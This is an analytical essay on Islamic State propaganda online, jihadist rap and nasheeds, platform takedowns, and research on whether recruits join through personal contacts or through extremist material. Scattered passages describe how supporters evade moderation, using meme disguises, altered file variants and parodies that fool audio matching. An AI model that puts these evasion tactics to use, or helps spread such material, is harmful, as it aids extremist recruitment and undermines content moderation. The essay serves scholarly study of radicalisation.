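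Rose and AC included only groups that had formed since 2018, had an average age under 25 and had some connection to violence, incitement or arrests. They studied public posts and attempts to recruit, but not private chats or whether the attempts succeeded. A sample of youth groups will contain young organisers, so it cannot show whether teenagers more often join through other teenagers or through adults. It does show that some teenagers do more than receive extremist material.

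Measuring a shift from official to supporter-made material would require counting both by the same method at two dates, and no researcher has done this. The case for a shift rests on separate snapshots and on the judgement of people who have watched these networks for years. For Islamic State, the case is strongest for a shift in who edits the material. Official offices still supply much of what supporters cut up, translate and repost.

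### Memes and the limits of "propaganda"

Videos by supporters of extremist groups often resemble ordinary TikTok videos. Between January and July 2024, three researchers collected TikTok videos that explicitly supported al-Qaeda or Islamic State. One of them opened an anonymous account, searched for hashtags in English and Arabic, and interacted with the results, including by liking them, so that TikTok would recommend more. The researcher saved over 300 videos. Many used memes, pop songs or video games, sometimes to disguise the message from moderators. By October 2025, only 25 of the saved videos were still available.

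The researchers used an account trained to find jihadist videos, so their results are weak evidence of what an ordinary user sees. They state that they cannot judge how common or successful the various styles are. They did not investigate who had posted the videos beyond what the posters' accounts displayed, although the style suggested supporters rather than official media staff. They also left out ambivalent videos to avoid treating ordinary religious expression as extremist.

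For GNET's *Meme-To-Radicalisation Pipeline* (2026), Jonathan Suseno Sarwono studied ambivalent posts from Indonesian accounts on TikTok and Instagram from March to August 2026. The accounts combine Islamic State footage and jihadist chants with jokes about everyday economic troubles. Sarwono found them by searching for particular audio tracks and for phrases mixing Indonesian slang with extremist terms, and by using the platforms' recommendations of similar creators. He concluded from the accounts' digital footprints that most had no genuine ideological tie to Islamic State.

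The two findings are compatible because one study selected explicit support and the other looked for dark humour. Sarwono's conclusion about motives is less secure than it sounds, because a sympathiser who wanted deniability would try to look like someone who was only joking. Sarwono also read the comments to separate people enjoying the joke from people endorsing the group, which gives some evidence about the audience even when the maker's motives are unclear.

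Suppose a supporter posts a clip from an Islamic State film to win admiration for the group, and a bored teenager posts the same clip with a caption about his wages. The clip is propaganda in both posts because the film's makers wanted to change how people think and act for the group's benefit. It would be a mistake to call the teenager a propagandist, because he isn't posting it for that purpose, but his post still shows the clip to people who might never have looked for it.

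Sarwono argues that such jokes make extremist symbols seem normal, and that sympathisers can then use the trend to find recruits. He may be right, but showing it would require following the audience over time. Videos made in games are similarly hard to assess. Some TikTok users re-create Islamic State videos inside Roblox, a game platform popular with children, and Ayad thinks these videos are partly role play. But one of the videos included a call to "eliminate" unbelievers and received 26,700 views.

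Moderators cannot settle these cases by looking for a logo, because a joke can include official footage with the logo still visible and a sincere supporter's clip may have no logo. A platform that removes all Islamic State footage will take down the teenager's post along with the supporter's, and probably some news reports. If it removes only posts meant to help the group, moderators must guess at intentions they can rarely check.

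### What removal achieved on Twitter and Telegram

Twitter offers the clearest before-and-after comparison. Berger and Morgan found that it suspended 678 of about 20,000 pro-Islamic State accounts, or 3.4%, between September 2014 and January 2015. By 2017 it was suspending accounts far more aggressively. Conway and her colleagues tracked 722 pro-Islamic State accounts and 451 accounts that supported other jihadist groups, such as the Taliban, between February and April of that year.

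| | Pro-Islamic State | Other jihadist |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended within 5 days of creation | More than 25% | Less than 1% |
| Suspended within 70 days of creation | About 65% | Less than 20% |

Twitter suspended some accounts before the researchers could record them, so the true rates for Islamic State were probably higher. The other jihadist accounts were a convenience sample and may not be typical.

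The median pro-Islamic State account on Twitter had 177 followers in 2014 and 14 in 2017. Many supporters had also replaced their jihadist pictures and names with blank avatars and random letters, which made it hard for them to recognise each other. Conway and her colleagues concluded that the community on Twitter had almost ceased to exist.

Islamic State was still releasing new videos, picture stories and other items every day. On Monday 3 April 2017, 153 accounts sent 842 tweets with links to that day's releases. All of them were active at seven the next morning, but only 35% lasted until midnight. Supporters seemed to have created 50 of the accounts that Monday evening just to post links, and 24% of those survived. By then a similar number of new accounts had appeared to spread the next day's releases. The average number of web addresses holding new releases rose from 42 a day in the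 February sample to 52 in April. On 12 April, 30% of the links from all three months still worked.

Many supporters had already moved to Telegram, where Europol, the EU's police agency, organised several campaigns against them. CREST's *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration*, by Amarasingam, Maher and Winter, compares two of these campaigns using 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups.

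| | October 2018 | November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| New channels created afterwards | 12 | 105 |
| Average life of a new channel | 302 days | 14 days |
| Average posts per day in a new channel | 4.6 | 56.8 |

The 2018 campaign had only a modest effect. Online Jihad's *Media Mujahidin on Telegram* (2019), published a few months before the second campaign, likewise argued that removals had left the core of the network intact and mainly inconvenienced outside commentators. After the second campaign, in November 2019, activity fell sharply and stayed low. Supporters opened more channels and posted faster, but their followers had to find a new channel about every two weeks. Amarasingam, Maher and Winter attribute the difference to sustained pressure combined with offline police work. A single day of deletions would probably have achieved much less.

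Official output seems to have continued through this campaign too. A contemporary analysis, republished by the activist group Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently, found no noticeable decline in dispatches and photo reports from Islamic State's media headquarters, although even well-connected supporters had much more trouble reaching them. The BBC's *Europol disrupts Islamic State propaganda machine* mentions only a handful of new statements in the first days, but it also reports a drop in visibility and reach. *Islamic State Adjusts Strategy to Remain on Telegram* (Gluck, 2020) similarly describes the group's channels as disrupted and fragmented after several months of sustained pressure.

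Removing material can also change who spreads it. The political scientist Tamar Mitts examined 114 militant and hate organisations across 67 platforms for her book *Safe Havens for Hate*. In a review of the book, *Whack-a-Mole No More*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2025) reports Mitts's finding that when several platforms adopt stricter rules, organisations struggle to keep official accounts and their material spreads through unofficial ones instead. Part of the shift towards supporters may therefore result from moderation. Olaizola Rosenblat objects that Mitts measured strictness by counting the kinds of content that a platform's written rules prohibit, although enforcement often differs from the rules.

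### Where people go after a ban

Mitts argues that extremist groups look for the platform with the largest audience among those that will tolerate them. A group forced onto a smaller platform can lose much of its audience. Britain First, an anti-Muslim group, had 1.8 million followers on Facebook before the company banned it in 2018, and never attracted a comparable following on Gab or Telegram.

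However, the people who do move may become more active. Mitts (2021), in *Banned*, studied Gab, a social network that removes very little and is popular with the American far right. Of 93,004 Gab users in her data, 30,444 had active Twitter accounts under the same screen name. She recorded when Twitter suspended any of them and measured hate speech with software trained on hand-labelled posts. She then compared changes over time in the Gab posts of suspended users and other users. Hate speech on Gab rose among users Twitter had suspended.

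Mitts treats the timing of suspensions as close to random, but if some users were becoming angrier before Twitter suspended them, their posts on Gab might have worsened anyway. The increase on Gab is also not necessarily an increase overall, since people may have posted there what they would otherwise have posted on Twitter, where many more users would have seen it. Everyone in the study already had a Gab account, so the results leave out people who gave up on social media after a ban or had never heard of Gab.

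Studies of other bans had similar results. Falkenberg, Baronchelli and a colleague compared 15 million posts on Gettr, another lightly moderated network, with 12 million tweets. People banned from Twitter were about five times as active on Gettr as similar Gettr users who still had Twitter accounts, though the two groups posted similar content. Buntain, Innes and colleagues (2023) found that after platforms banned many accounts in January 2021, toxic language on Twitter and Reddit rose briefly and then returned to normal, while Gab became more toxic.

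This research covers the far right, mostly in the United States. Far-right users could move to networks that welcomed them. Islamic State's supporters have fewer such networks, but they keep looking. After the 2019 campaign, they tried at least five platforms, including Twitter again. GNET (2026) reports that in January 2026 they were discussing how to use UpScrolled, a new social network that had just passed a million users.

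Smaller platforms also draw a more committed audience. Conway and her colleagues suggest that Telegram exposed fewer people to Islamic State than Twitter had, but that the group's community on Telegram may have been more dedicated. If material mainly reinforces people who are already interested, removing it could drastically cut the audience and still miss many of the people most likely to act. None of these studies counted how many people joined a group, so the effect on recruitment is unknown.

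### Whether reach or supply was scarce

The record from Twitter and Telegram suggests that Islamic State could produce more material than it could get people to see. Its audiences shrank even as it kept releasing new material. If a shortage of material had limited its audience, removing accounts would have mattered little as long as each good video could be shared some other way.

Supporters can also still find an audience with decade-old material, so they do not obviously need new material. One TikTok account in Ayad's 2026 sample drew more than 283,000 views with snippets of official videos from Islamic State's early years. An Instagram account drew 709,000 views with 90 videos, the most popular of which featured recordings of dead leaders. Ayad also found that individual supporters' accounts were getting more engagement than in earlier monitoring, but could not tell whether this was due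 to weaker moderation, platform design or better tactics.

One small outlet provides a more direct test. It used AI to remake notorious scenes from Islamic State videos in the style of Japanese animation, and Ayad writes that it seemed to appeal to supporters. It lasted two months because it was constantly removed from Telegram and Facebook. A single case proves little, but this is what one would expect if outlets are limited by reach rather than by how easily they can produce material.

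Some kinds of material may still be scarce. Arabic videos are of little use to someone who speaks only Bengali, and supporters have put real effort into translation. In Ayad's sample, Bengali-language accounts had the highest engagement on Facebook for unaltered official videos. But those accounts also appeared to be moderated less than others, so their high engagement is not clear evidence of strong demand for Bengali material. When a platform automatically blocks copies of known files, supporters also need altered versions, which take time to make.

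These exceptions matter for the second and third premises of the argument for refusal. A model that writes one more general speech praising Islamic State adds to material the group already has plenty of. Translations into a neglected language, or a steady stream of new variants, could do more, because they would help existing material reach people it now misses.

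## Rap, religious chants and the appeal of jihadist style

Many of the clips that Islamic State's supporters post have a soundtrack but hardly any argument. One might show a fighter riding past on a pick-up truck while men chant in Arabic. The appeal of such clips may be "jihadi cool", a term Marc Sageman used in 2008. People who use the term usually also claim that some young people in the West are first drawn by jihadism's style, its defiance and the company it offers, and take up the doctrine later or never. If this is true, a song could help to recruit people without convincing them of anything.

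### Hip-hop's older link with Islam

*Rap, Islam and Jihadi Cool* (Qvotrup Jensen, Fuglsang Larsen and Sandberg, 2021) examines what rap contributes to the appeal of jihadist style. It combines published histories of hip-hop with an online search for jihadist rap, defined as rap that incorporates jihadist symbols and messages. The study covers songs, videos and record covers but did not include research on listeners.

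The argument starts with street culture, where being cool means looking dangerous while staying calm. In the 1980s and 1990s, American rappers gave Islam some of this quality. Many had ties to the Nation of Islam, a Black nationalist movement founded in 1930, or to its offshoot the Five Percenters, who teach that Black men have the potential to be God. On one album cover, the rapper Ice Cube stands between young men in street clothes and men in the Nation's suits and bow ties, reading the Nation's newspaper. Young Muslims in Europe, often treated as outsiders, could then adopt an existing link between Islam and defiance. Jihadist rappers kept the guns and anger of gangsta rap but aimed them at Western governments instead of the police. They also called for violence against unbelievers, which was new in Islam's history in hip-hop.

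The researchers call this *bricolage*, the building of a new style out of existing symbols. They describe Islam in hip-hop as a "floating signifier", a symbol whose meaning depends on who uses it. It stood for Black pride to a Five Percenter in New York and for pride in being Muslim to some German rap groups. The continuity is mainly stylistic. The Nation of Islam and the Five Percenters hold very different beliefs from militant Sunnis, and the researchers write that neither can be blamed for jihadist recruitment.

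This history explains how jihadist rap became possible, but it can't show that the songs attracted anyone because it includes no evidence from listeners. Qvotrup Jensen and colleagues warn against equating listening to jihadist rap with later involvement in violence. They also describe the genre as marginal, and think this is probably because strict Salafis, who want to return to the practice of the earliest Muslims, reject the music and most rap fans have no interest in extremism.

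### From "Dirty Kuffar" to Denis Cuspert

One of the first jihadist rap songs was "Dirty Kuffar", which the British group Sheikh Terra and the Soul Salah Crew released online in 2004. *Kuffar* is Arabic for unbelievers. The song calls for the death of named Western leaders over a mixture of rap and dancehall. In the video, the performers wear camouflage jackets and hold a gun in one hand and a Quran in the other. In Vice's *Kill Whitey*, Mohammed al-Massari, a Saudi dissident in London, said that the song was about joy at the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that the group would not say so publicly. The group may not have shared his interpretation.

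Mumisa (2007) reports in *Islam, rap and cultural harmony* that jurors in the trial over the attempted London bombings of 21 July 2005 watched the video. Its use in court does not show that it influenced the defendants. Mumisa also describes Muslims who use rap to present a moderate picture of their faith.

British newspapers sometimes missed such differences. In 2006 they called an album by Fun-Da-Mental "jihad rap"; the band described its militant anti-racism as its jihad. *Pantomime Terror*, a paper from Goldsmiths, University of London, recounts how the press caricatured the band's Aki Nawaz as a "suicide rapper". He set out to provoke people about the war on terror, which is different from asking them to join al-Qaeda.

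Omar Hammami, by contrast, rapped for a jihadist group. He grew up in Alabama, moved to Somalia in 2006 and joined al-Shabaab, which later became al-Qaeda's affiliate there. *The Day The Music Died*, a post on a sanctions law blog, calls him the group's "lyricist" and notes that the United States put him under sanctions in 2011. His English-language raps appeared only after he joined, so they cannot explain why he did, but they suggest what al-Shabaab hoped would appeal to young English speakers. Al-Shabaab's own fighters killed him in 2013, after he fell out with its leaders.

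Denis Cuspert was a rapper before he became a jihadist. He was born in Berlin to a German mother and a Ghanaian father who soon left. As Strømmen recounts in *From rap to jihad*, he clashed with a strict stepfather, joined a youth gang and committed petty crimes. He had some success as the gangsta rapper Deso Dogg, then gave up rap in 2010 and began singing Islamic chants in German.

Cuspert later went to Syria. The US State Department says he joined Islamic State in 2012 (Klapper, 2015, *U.S. names German global terrorist for helping Islamic State*). That date is doubtful, because Islamic State did not announce its expansion into Syria until April 2013, and *The Pop Star Of Jihad* (Barshad, 2016) places him with a different militant group, Junud al-Sham, that summer. Shelling by the Syrian air force had left him in a coma for nearly a week, and he described his recovery in an interview posted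 online.

By 2014, German intelligence had compiled a 25-page dossier on Cuspert. XXL's *Rapper Deso Dogg Is Listed As An ISIS Terrorist* quotes it as calling him a well-known "demagogue of the armed Jihad". The Independent's *Deso Dogg, former rapper, named an Isis terrorist by US* reports that the State Department said he "appears to serve" as a recruiter of German speakers. His past probably made him more useful to the group, since a former gangster who has found God makes a better story than an anonymous voice. But his reputation as a recruiter doesn't show how many people he recruited. His biography also includes gang life, crime and family conflict, any of which could explain his path as well as rap does.

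In 2015, an album apparently from Germany set one of Cuspert's chants to a backing track from a Jay-Z song. Qvotrup Jensen and colleagues take this as an example of jihadist and street culture merging, which helps to build solidarity. The album's title, *Straight Outta Syria*, puns on a famous gangsta rap record, and the track is called "Pepsi, Basmati und Kuffr", so whoever made it may well have been joking.

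### Why jihadists chant without instruments

Cuspert had to switch from rap to religious chants because his new movement rejected rap. In January 2014, Islamic State forbade stringed instruments and song, saying that they distract people from God and the Quran and corrupt the heart. The following year, one of its members burned the piano of Aeham Ahmad, a pianist in a suburb of Damascus. Many Muslims disagree with this ban, and some Islamic State videos seem to use synthesisers anyway.

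A nasheed, or Islamic vocal chant, gets around the ban because singers can perform it without instruments. Most nasheeds have nothing to do with violence. People sing them at weddings and on the Prophet's birthday, and some are pop songs with music videos. Ines Weinrich, who studies Arab music, compares these traditions with jihadist chants in *Jihadi Audiovisuality and its Entanglements* (2020), edited by Günther and Pfeifer. She argues that unaccompanied voices remind listeners of prayer and Quran recitation, and that some singers strengthen the resemblance by following the pronunciation rules of recitation. The sound can make a cause seem genuinely Islamic whatever the words are.

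Other features have secular origins. "Through Our Jihad", a well-known battle chant, has a musical structure similar to that of "My Homeland", a patriotic hymn with no religious content that became Iraq's national anthem in 2004. Both use a steady beat, short phrases and stylised fanfares. Weinrich finds no fixed musical pattern that sets jihadist chants apart, so the tune alone would be a poor way to recognise one.

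Video makers often use a chant to show viewers how to feel about the pictures. Alexandra Dick and Larissa-Diana Fuhrmann, in the same volume, discuss "Clashing of the Swords", which Islamic State released in May 2014. It is fast, at 130 beats per minute, and the group used it for scenes of shootings and killings, so anyone who knew the chant would know what kind of video was coming. Dick and Fuhrmann also cite an analysis of the 17 most frequent chants in 58 Islamic State videos from 2015 and 2016. Thirteen were about fighting, and 11 ran at 118 beats per minute or faster.

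Slower chants, by contrast, can address a recruit's guilt about leaving his family. In "Be Steadfast, O My Soul", a fighter remembers his mother crying as he left and tells himself that he was right to go. One version adds gunfire, explosions and a woman's voice giving a mother's blessing. A recruit who feels the same guilt hears the fighter overcome it, which may work better than telling the recruit that he has nothing to feel guilty about.

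Chants also matter to people who have already joined. Mohammad, who entered Islamic State at 13 and won one of its chanting competitions, said in a documentary that chants gave fighters confidence and made them feel important. Carin Berg took the closest look at how groups use them, spending nine months with supporters and musicians of Hamas and Hizbullah in Lebanon. Neither is a jihadist group, and both allow instruments, so her findings may not fully apply to jihadist groups. At rallies, the organisers chose songs to set the mood and steer what the crowd shouted. Supporters then played the same songs at home and in the car, sometimes because they liked them and sometimes because they considered few other songs permissible.

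Anwar al-Awlaki, an al-Qaeda preacher, wrote that a good nasheed, or religious chant, could reach people whom a lecture or a book could not. He was well placed to judge what spreads, but a chant can reach people without converting them. Some scholars argue that the repeated choruses help listeners absorb the message. Dick and Fuhrmann doubt that Islamic State could have planned such indoctrination, and think that repetition may mainly reach listeners who know Arabic and have heard jihadist material before. A German teenager who speaks no Arabic hears only voices, a beat and perhaps the sound of swords, so if the chant appeals to him, better lyrics would add little.

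### Whether taste can explain who joins

The obvious objection is that rap is too popular to explain something as rare as joining a jihadist group. Many recruits would be rap fans even if the music had no effect on recruitment, and the same problem arises with widely watched videos.

Jihadist rap is so rare that very few people can have joined jihadist groups because of it. An IranWire article on Abdel Bary, a London rapper who went to Syria, describes the genre as so fringe that it is "virtually non-existent". People searching Abdel Bary's lyrics for signs of what he would do find very little. The article also quotes Peter Mandaville, a professor of Islamic studies, who says that most artists in that scene have no desire to express extremist views.

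Qureshi (2015), of the British advocacy group CAGE, similarly argues that the vast majority of young Muslims who adopt a wider counter-culture of Islamic music never commit political violence. He dates this counter-culture to the early 1990s and compares the alarm about these young people with earlier American reactions to songs by N.W.A and Ice-T's band Body Count.

Defenders of the jihadi cool explanation can accept all of this. They need only claim that style helps determine which movement attracts a person who is already looking for one. An angry young man who wants status and comrades could join a gang, a political party or a jihadist group, and he may choose the one whose members look and sound like people he admires. On this view, the number of rap fans who never radicalise is irrelevant, because most of them were not looking for a movement to join.

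To test this, researchers would have to compare people who joined different groups and see whether their earlier tastes predicted which one they chose. Qvotrup Jensen and colleagues instead offer two life stories. John Walker Lindh, an American whom US forces captured in Afghanistan in 2001, first encountered Islam through Five Percenter hip-hop, then moved to mainstream Sunni teaching and later to militancy. Maajid Nawaz, a former British Islamist, wrote that the same kind of music had suddenly made it "cool to be a Muslim". He joined Hizb ut-Tahrir, which wants a caliphate but did not ask him to fight for one. The music may have made Islam attractive to both men, but they joined different kinds of group, and Lindh took at least one further step before militancy, so their stories support the defenders less than they might seem to.

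More direct testimony comes from Vienna, where youth workers made online videos with young people, some of whom had left the jihadist scene. In Günther and Pfeifer's volume, members of the project report that the young people said even the way pick-up trucks appeared in Islamic State's videos was enough to spark interest. One first heard of *takfir*, the practice of declaring other Muslims unbelievers, in a propaganda video, and became interested in the doctrine only after hearing the word again in videos of preachers. These are the memories of a few people who chose to take part, but they fit the modest version of jihadi cool better than anything in the study of rap does.

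The project also made videos that imitate Islamic State's camera work and include nasheeds, but tell the stories of young people who reject the group. The style can evidently be separated from the cause, though it is unknown whether it works as well against the group.

### A prison song, a parody and an invitation

Suppose a rapper records a song in drill, a bleak and often violent style of hip-hop. He describes his cell, threatens his rivals and greets his Muslim friends on the prison wing. The song is not recruitment material, because it is not meant to win anyone over to a movement. His religious vocabulary and threats are weak evidence of an intent to recruit, since Islamic phrases have been common in hip-hop since the 1980s and drill has a highly ambiguous relationship to actual violence. But if an Islamic State supporter laid the same recording over footage of the group's prisoners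 and added a call to free them, the video would be recruitment material.

A satire can look much more suspicious than the drill song. In 2015, parodies of "Clashing of the Swords" became a craze in Egypt. In one, men in black balaclavas stand in a living room and hold knives to the throats of people kneeling in front of them. It resembles an execution video for 15 seconds, and then everyone starts dancing. Another parody keeps the chant's original audio and adds absurd English subtitles based on what the Arabic words sound like, so software that checked only the audio could not distinguish it from the original. YouTube has taken down the subtitled parody.

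Another user posted a piano version that also teaches people how to play the chant, and the intention behind it is less clear. Dick and Fuhrmann count it as resistance to Islamic State whatever the maker intended, because the group bans pianos, though they accept that it may also promote the chant. Calling it resistance seems generous, because a sympathiser who cares little about the rules on music could enjoy it too.

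In the third song, the singer names Islamic State, praises one of its attacks and invites listeners to join. Those lyrics make it recruitment material, whether it is a rap or a nasheed, and even if the singing is too poor to attract anyone. A court or a documentary could still play it without recruiting for the group, just as the London jurors could watch "Dirty Kuffar" as evidence.

Real chants are often less explicit. In "Clashing of the Swords", the verse that calls on a "brother" to rise and march names no group and no attack. Listeners connect it with Islamic State because of the videos and the chant's reputation. "Be Steadfast, O My Soul" is even more ambiguous. Weinrich found about a hundred videos of it on YouTube, including some by opposing groups that had changed the cities and armies in the lyrics to suit themselves. The tune and the lines about the fighter's mother don't identify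 the army he left home to join.

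## Personal contacts and exposure to material as causes of joining

In February 2015, three schoolgirls left east London to join Islamic State in Syria. Cottee and Cunliffe quote a newspaper report that described them as "brainwashed in their bedrooms", and one of them had followed scores of Twitter accounts that supported the group. But the girls were also school friends, and another friend from their school had made the same journey about two months earlier.

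There are two main explanations for cases like this, and they lead to different predictions. One is that people join through someone they know, who vouches for them, shows them how to join or goes with them. The other is that material changes what people believe, and they then look for a way to act on their new beliefs.

| | If contacts bring people in | If material brings people in |
|---|---|---|
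| Where recruits live | In a few towns and neighbourhoods | Anywhere people can get the material |
| How they leave | In groups | Often alone |
| What comes first | A relationship with someone involved | A change of belief |
| Who does not join | People without contacts, however much they watch | People who never see the material, whoever they know |

Both explanations are compatible with recruits having radical friends and watching extremist videos, so finding either among recruits does little to show which explanation is right. The last row would be the most informative, but researchers seldom have data on people who never joined. Joining could also require both a contact and a change of belief, in which case both predictions in that row would be correct.

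Many researchers have instead asked whether recruits radicalised online or offline. This doesn't separate the role of personal contacts from that of material, because contacts can be online, such as a friend on Telegram, and material can be offline, such as a recorded sermon handed out at a mosque. Even if every recruit had radicalised online, they might all have done so through other people.

### Friends, relatives and home towns

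Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, made the best-known case for personal contacts as a cause of joining. For *Understanding Terror Networks* (2004), he collected the biographies of 172 jihadists. About two-thirds had friends in the movement before they joined, or joined together with friends, and others followed relatives. Sageman concluded that these bonds usually came before commitment to the ideology. He did not compare the jihadists with young men who had such friends but stayed out.

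In 2008 Sageman wrote that "face-to-face radicalization has been replaced by online radicalization". He thought that online forums now gave young people the support they used to get from friends offline, so he was still explaining radicalization by contacts rather than by exposure to material.

The war in Syria let researchers check whether face-to-face contact had lost its importance. In *Social Network Analysis of German Foreign Fighters in Syria and Iraq*, Reynolds and Hafez (2019) found "meager support" for the theory that social media had radicalised the Germans who went to fight, and concluded that networks of peers mattered most.

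Reynolds used German press reports to compile profiles of 99 people who left between 2012 and 2015. About seven in ten knew at least one of the others before leaving. When he added links through recruiters, preachers and organisations, 79 of the 99 belonged to a single network. Of the other 20, four had clearly been recruited through social media and three more probably had, while four had probably joined through people they met in person. The press reports did not show how the remaining nine were recruited. He estimated that between 4% and 16% of the whole group were recruited online.

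The method probably exaggerates how connected the fighters were. Reynolds often found new names in articles about someone already on his list, so a fighter with friends in the movement was more likely to enter the sample than a loner.

Germany's domestic intelligence service, which had better sources, studied 378 people who had left for Syria by the middle of 2014. Of the 263 whose travel companions were known, 140 left with friends, 69 with relatives and 54 alone. The service also had information about the early influences on 221 people. Only 13 of them (6%) were recorded as influenced by the internet without any record of radical friends or relatives, or of involvement in Germany's Salafist scene. Security services may notice people because of their associates, so loners could be missing from these figures too.

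The "scene" is also hard to classify as either personal contact or exposure to material. It includes seminars by well-known preachers and stalls where activists gave away copies of the Quran. Someone who attended a seminar heard a speech and met people, and either could have influenced him.

Where the fighters lived also suggests that personal contacts influenced who joined. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at the US Military Academy, reports that nearly half of the people who left Germany had lived in just 13 cities. Press reports counted up to 20 from Wolfsburg and more than a dozen from Dinslaken, a town of about 70,000 people. Islamic State's videos were available in every German town, so availability alone cannot explain this pattern. The National Institute of Justice reports a similar pattern among Americans, who followed others from their town or neighbourhood much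 as migrants do.

Personal contact explains clusters of recruits well, but other causes can also produce them. Young men in one neighbourhood may share the same grievances and attend the same mosque. Friends tend to resemble each other, so two who leave together might each have left alone. Material can also reach a whole cluster through a single contact, if one member finds a video and shows it to the rest.

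To separate these possibilities, researchers need people with similar beliefs, only some of whom joined. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied such a group among civil rights volunteers. In 1964, organisers accepted hundreds of mostly white students for the dangerous work of registering Black voters in Mississippi. McAdam compared 720 who went with 239 who withdrew. Both groups strongly supported the cause, but those who went had more close ties to other volunteers. This is much stronger evidence that contacts matter than any list of recruits' friends, though registering voters is very different from joining Islamic State.

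### What convicted terrorists did online

Two sets of cases record online and offline behaviour in enough detail to compare the two. *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (2017), by Gill, Corner and colleagues, studied 223 people who were convicted of terrorism offences in British courts or died carrying out attacks in the UK between 1990 and 2014. Most were jihadists and the rest belonged to the extreme right. Two coders read press reports and court documents and recorded any evidence of particular behaviours. *Online Radicalisation*, by Herath and Whittaker, analysed 231 US cases of people who had acted for Islamic State since 2012. Almost half had travelled or tried to travel to join it, and 29% had plotted an attack.

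| Behaviour | UK cases | US cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any relevant online activity | 61% | 92% |
| Contact with fellow extremists online | 29% | More than 80% |
| Access to ideological content online | At least 30% | 70% |
| Attempts to recruit others online | 9% | 47% |
| Motivation to act from something seen online | 14% | 18% |

The American cases are more recent, and about nine in ten American adults use the internet anyway. The last row is more surprising, because the share of people who traced their decision to something they saw online was nearly the same in both samples, even though online contact and access to ideological content were both more than twice as common in the American cases. The two samples differ in country, ideology and type of offence, so this comparison cannot show a trend. But it suggests that someone can consume a lot of extremist material and still act for other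 reasons.

Some people in the UK data did describe a direct effect of extremist material. In May 2010 Roshonara Choudhry stabbed Stephen Timms, a British member of parliament. She told police that a YouTube video of the jihadist ideologue Abdullah Azzam had convinced her that "even women are supposed to fight". She reached this conclusion in April and soon began to prepare for the attack. Gill and colleagues point out that the sources rarely show whether such a video was the first extremist content a person saw or the latest in a long series.

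In both the UK and the US, extremists who were active online were more likely to have offline contacts too, which suggests that the internet was not replacing personal contact. In the UK sample, the odds of having a face-to-face network were 3.89 times as high for people who communicated with fellow extremists online as for those who did not. In the American data, the odds of having an offline network were 6.95 times as high for people with an online one. These are ratios of odds rather than of probabilities. If 25% of people without online contacts had an offline network, an odds ratio of 3.89 would mean that about 56% of those with online contacts had one.

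Herath and Whittaker grouped the American cases into four pathways. One, which they call "Integrated", combines a lot of contact with fellow extremists both online and offline. Gill and colleagues also suspect that online versus offline is a false dichotomy. A plotter might discuss with friends in person whether an attack is justified, and go online for technical information.

Part of the overlap could come from how the researchers coded their cases. Newspapers hardly ever report that a terrorist did *not* use a chat room, so coders in both projects treated missing information as a "no". A notorious case with hundreds of articles will then have many online and offline behaviours recorded, while an obscure one will have few of either. This would produce a positive correlation even if the behaviours were unrelated.

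Other biases make the internet's role look larger than it is. GNET notes that law enforcement is much more likely to notice online interactions than offline ones. Chat logs can survive for years, while private conversations in person usually leave no record. The American database also includes conversations with undercover agents as contacts, because the suspects believed they were talking to fellow extremists. That is reasonable for studying what suspects wanted, but it means that some of the recorded networks include FBI agents.

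Different online activities may relate to violence in different ways. Schumann, Kenyon and Binder, in *Identifying distinct types of internet use that predict the likelihood of planning* (2025), separate active uses, such as spreading propaganda and talking to fellow extremists, from passive ones, such as learning about an ideology or looking for tactical information. They relate these uses to attack planning among people convicted of terrorism offences in England and Wales. Since everyone in the sample was already involved in extremism, a difference between attackers and other offenders would help more with assessing prisoners than with explaining why people join. Someone who looks up tactical information may also have already decided to attack, in which case the search would predict an attack without having caused it.

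### Attackers who radicalised online

Hamid and Ariza (2022), in *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation*, examined whether jihadist attackers more often radicalised offline or online. They studied 439 people involved in 245 completed or foiled attacks in eight Western countries between 2014 and the end of 2020. They used about 600 sources and 40 interviews, and assigned each person to the setting where he or she appeared to have radicalised.

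| | Mostly offline | Mostly online |
|---|---|---|
| People | 238 | 77 |
| Share of all 439 | 54% | 18% |
| Share who completed an attack | 29% | 12% |
| People killed | 370 | 7 |

Another 2% had apparently radicalised through online propaganda alone, with no known social contact. The remaining quarter or so had radicalised in both settings, or Hamid and Ariza did not have enough information to decide.

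The 2% is the most relevant figure for comparing personal contacts with exposure to material. The 18% classed as "mostly online" also radicalised through other people, because that category required contact with like-minded people on an app such as Telegram, or guidance from a recruiter. Nearly everyone whom Hamid and Ariza could classify had some social contact with extremists, and online and offline radicalisation differed mainly in where that contact took place.

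However, the 2% may be too low. Hamid and Ariza used this category only when the authorities had publicly described someone in those terms, and it contains just eight people. All eight completed their attacks, though none killed anyone. Police often uncover plots through the plotter's contacts, and several people who had radicalised online approached an informer or undercover agent for help. People with no contacts avoid that risk, so the police may catch fewer of them before they attack. Loners who never plan an attack would not appear in the database.

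Hamid and Ariza say that people who had radicalised offline were three times as likely to complete an attack, but this is a ratio of odds, and the completion rates in the table differ by a factor of about 2.4. The difference in deaths depends heavily on a few very large attacks, including those in Paris in 2015 and Nice in 2016. These findings don't show that offline contacts bring more people into a movement, because everyone in the database had plotted or carried out an attack, and success in an attack is poor evidence of how someone joined.

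Their results for young people suggest that radicalisation may be moving online. Of the roughly 50 minors, 38% had radicalised mostly online, compared with 15% of the adults. But relatives still played a large part, having recruited half of the minors who had radicalised offline.

Bournemouth University (2022) summarises an analysis of reports written between 2010 and 2021 on 437 convicted extremists in England and Wales. The role of the internet grew over the period, and online radicalisation increased most among women and people over 25, which makes it harder to see this as mainly a change among the young. Younger offenders may have been using the internet heavily from the start, which would leave less room for an increase.

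### How people respond to extremist videos

The studies of terrorists provide little evidence of how extremist material affects an ordinary viewer. Cottee and Cunliffe's survey, which ran from September 2016 to March 2017, is one of the few attempts to find out. About 3,000 people responded, mostly from North America and Britain, and their mean age was 30. They watched four clips from official Islamic State videos, each one or two minutes long and edited to remove graphic violence.

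Many people admired the videos without liking the group. Sixty per cent of respondents rated the production of Denis Cuspert's music video as good or very good, although 75% disliked his chant. Another clip showed a fighter giving toys to children in Raqqa, and 28% of respondents said it gave them a "warm feeling", as did 26% of those who felt negatively about Islamic State. The most violent clip showed fighters leading captured soldiers to their execution and stopped just before the killing. A third of respondents (41% of the men and 16% of the women) wanted to see more.

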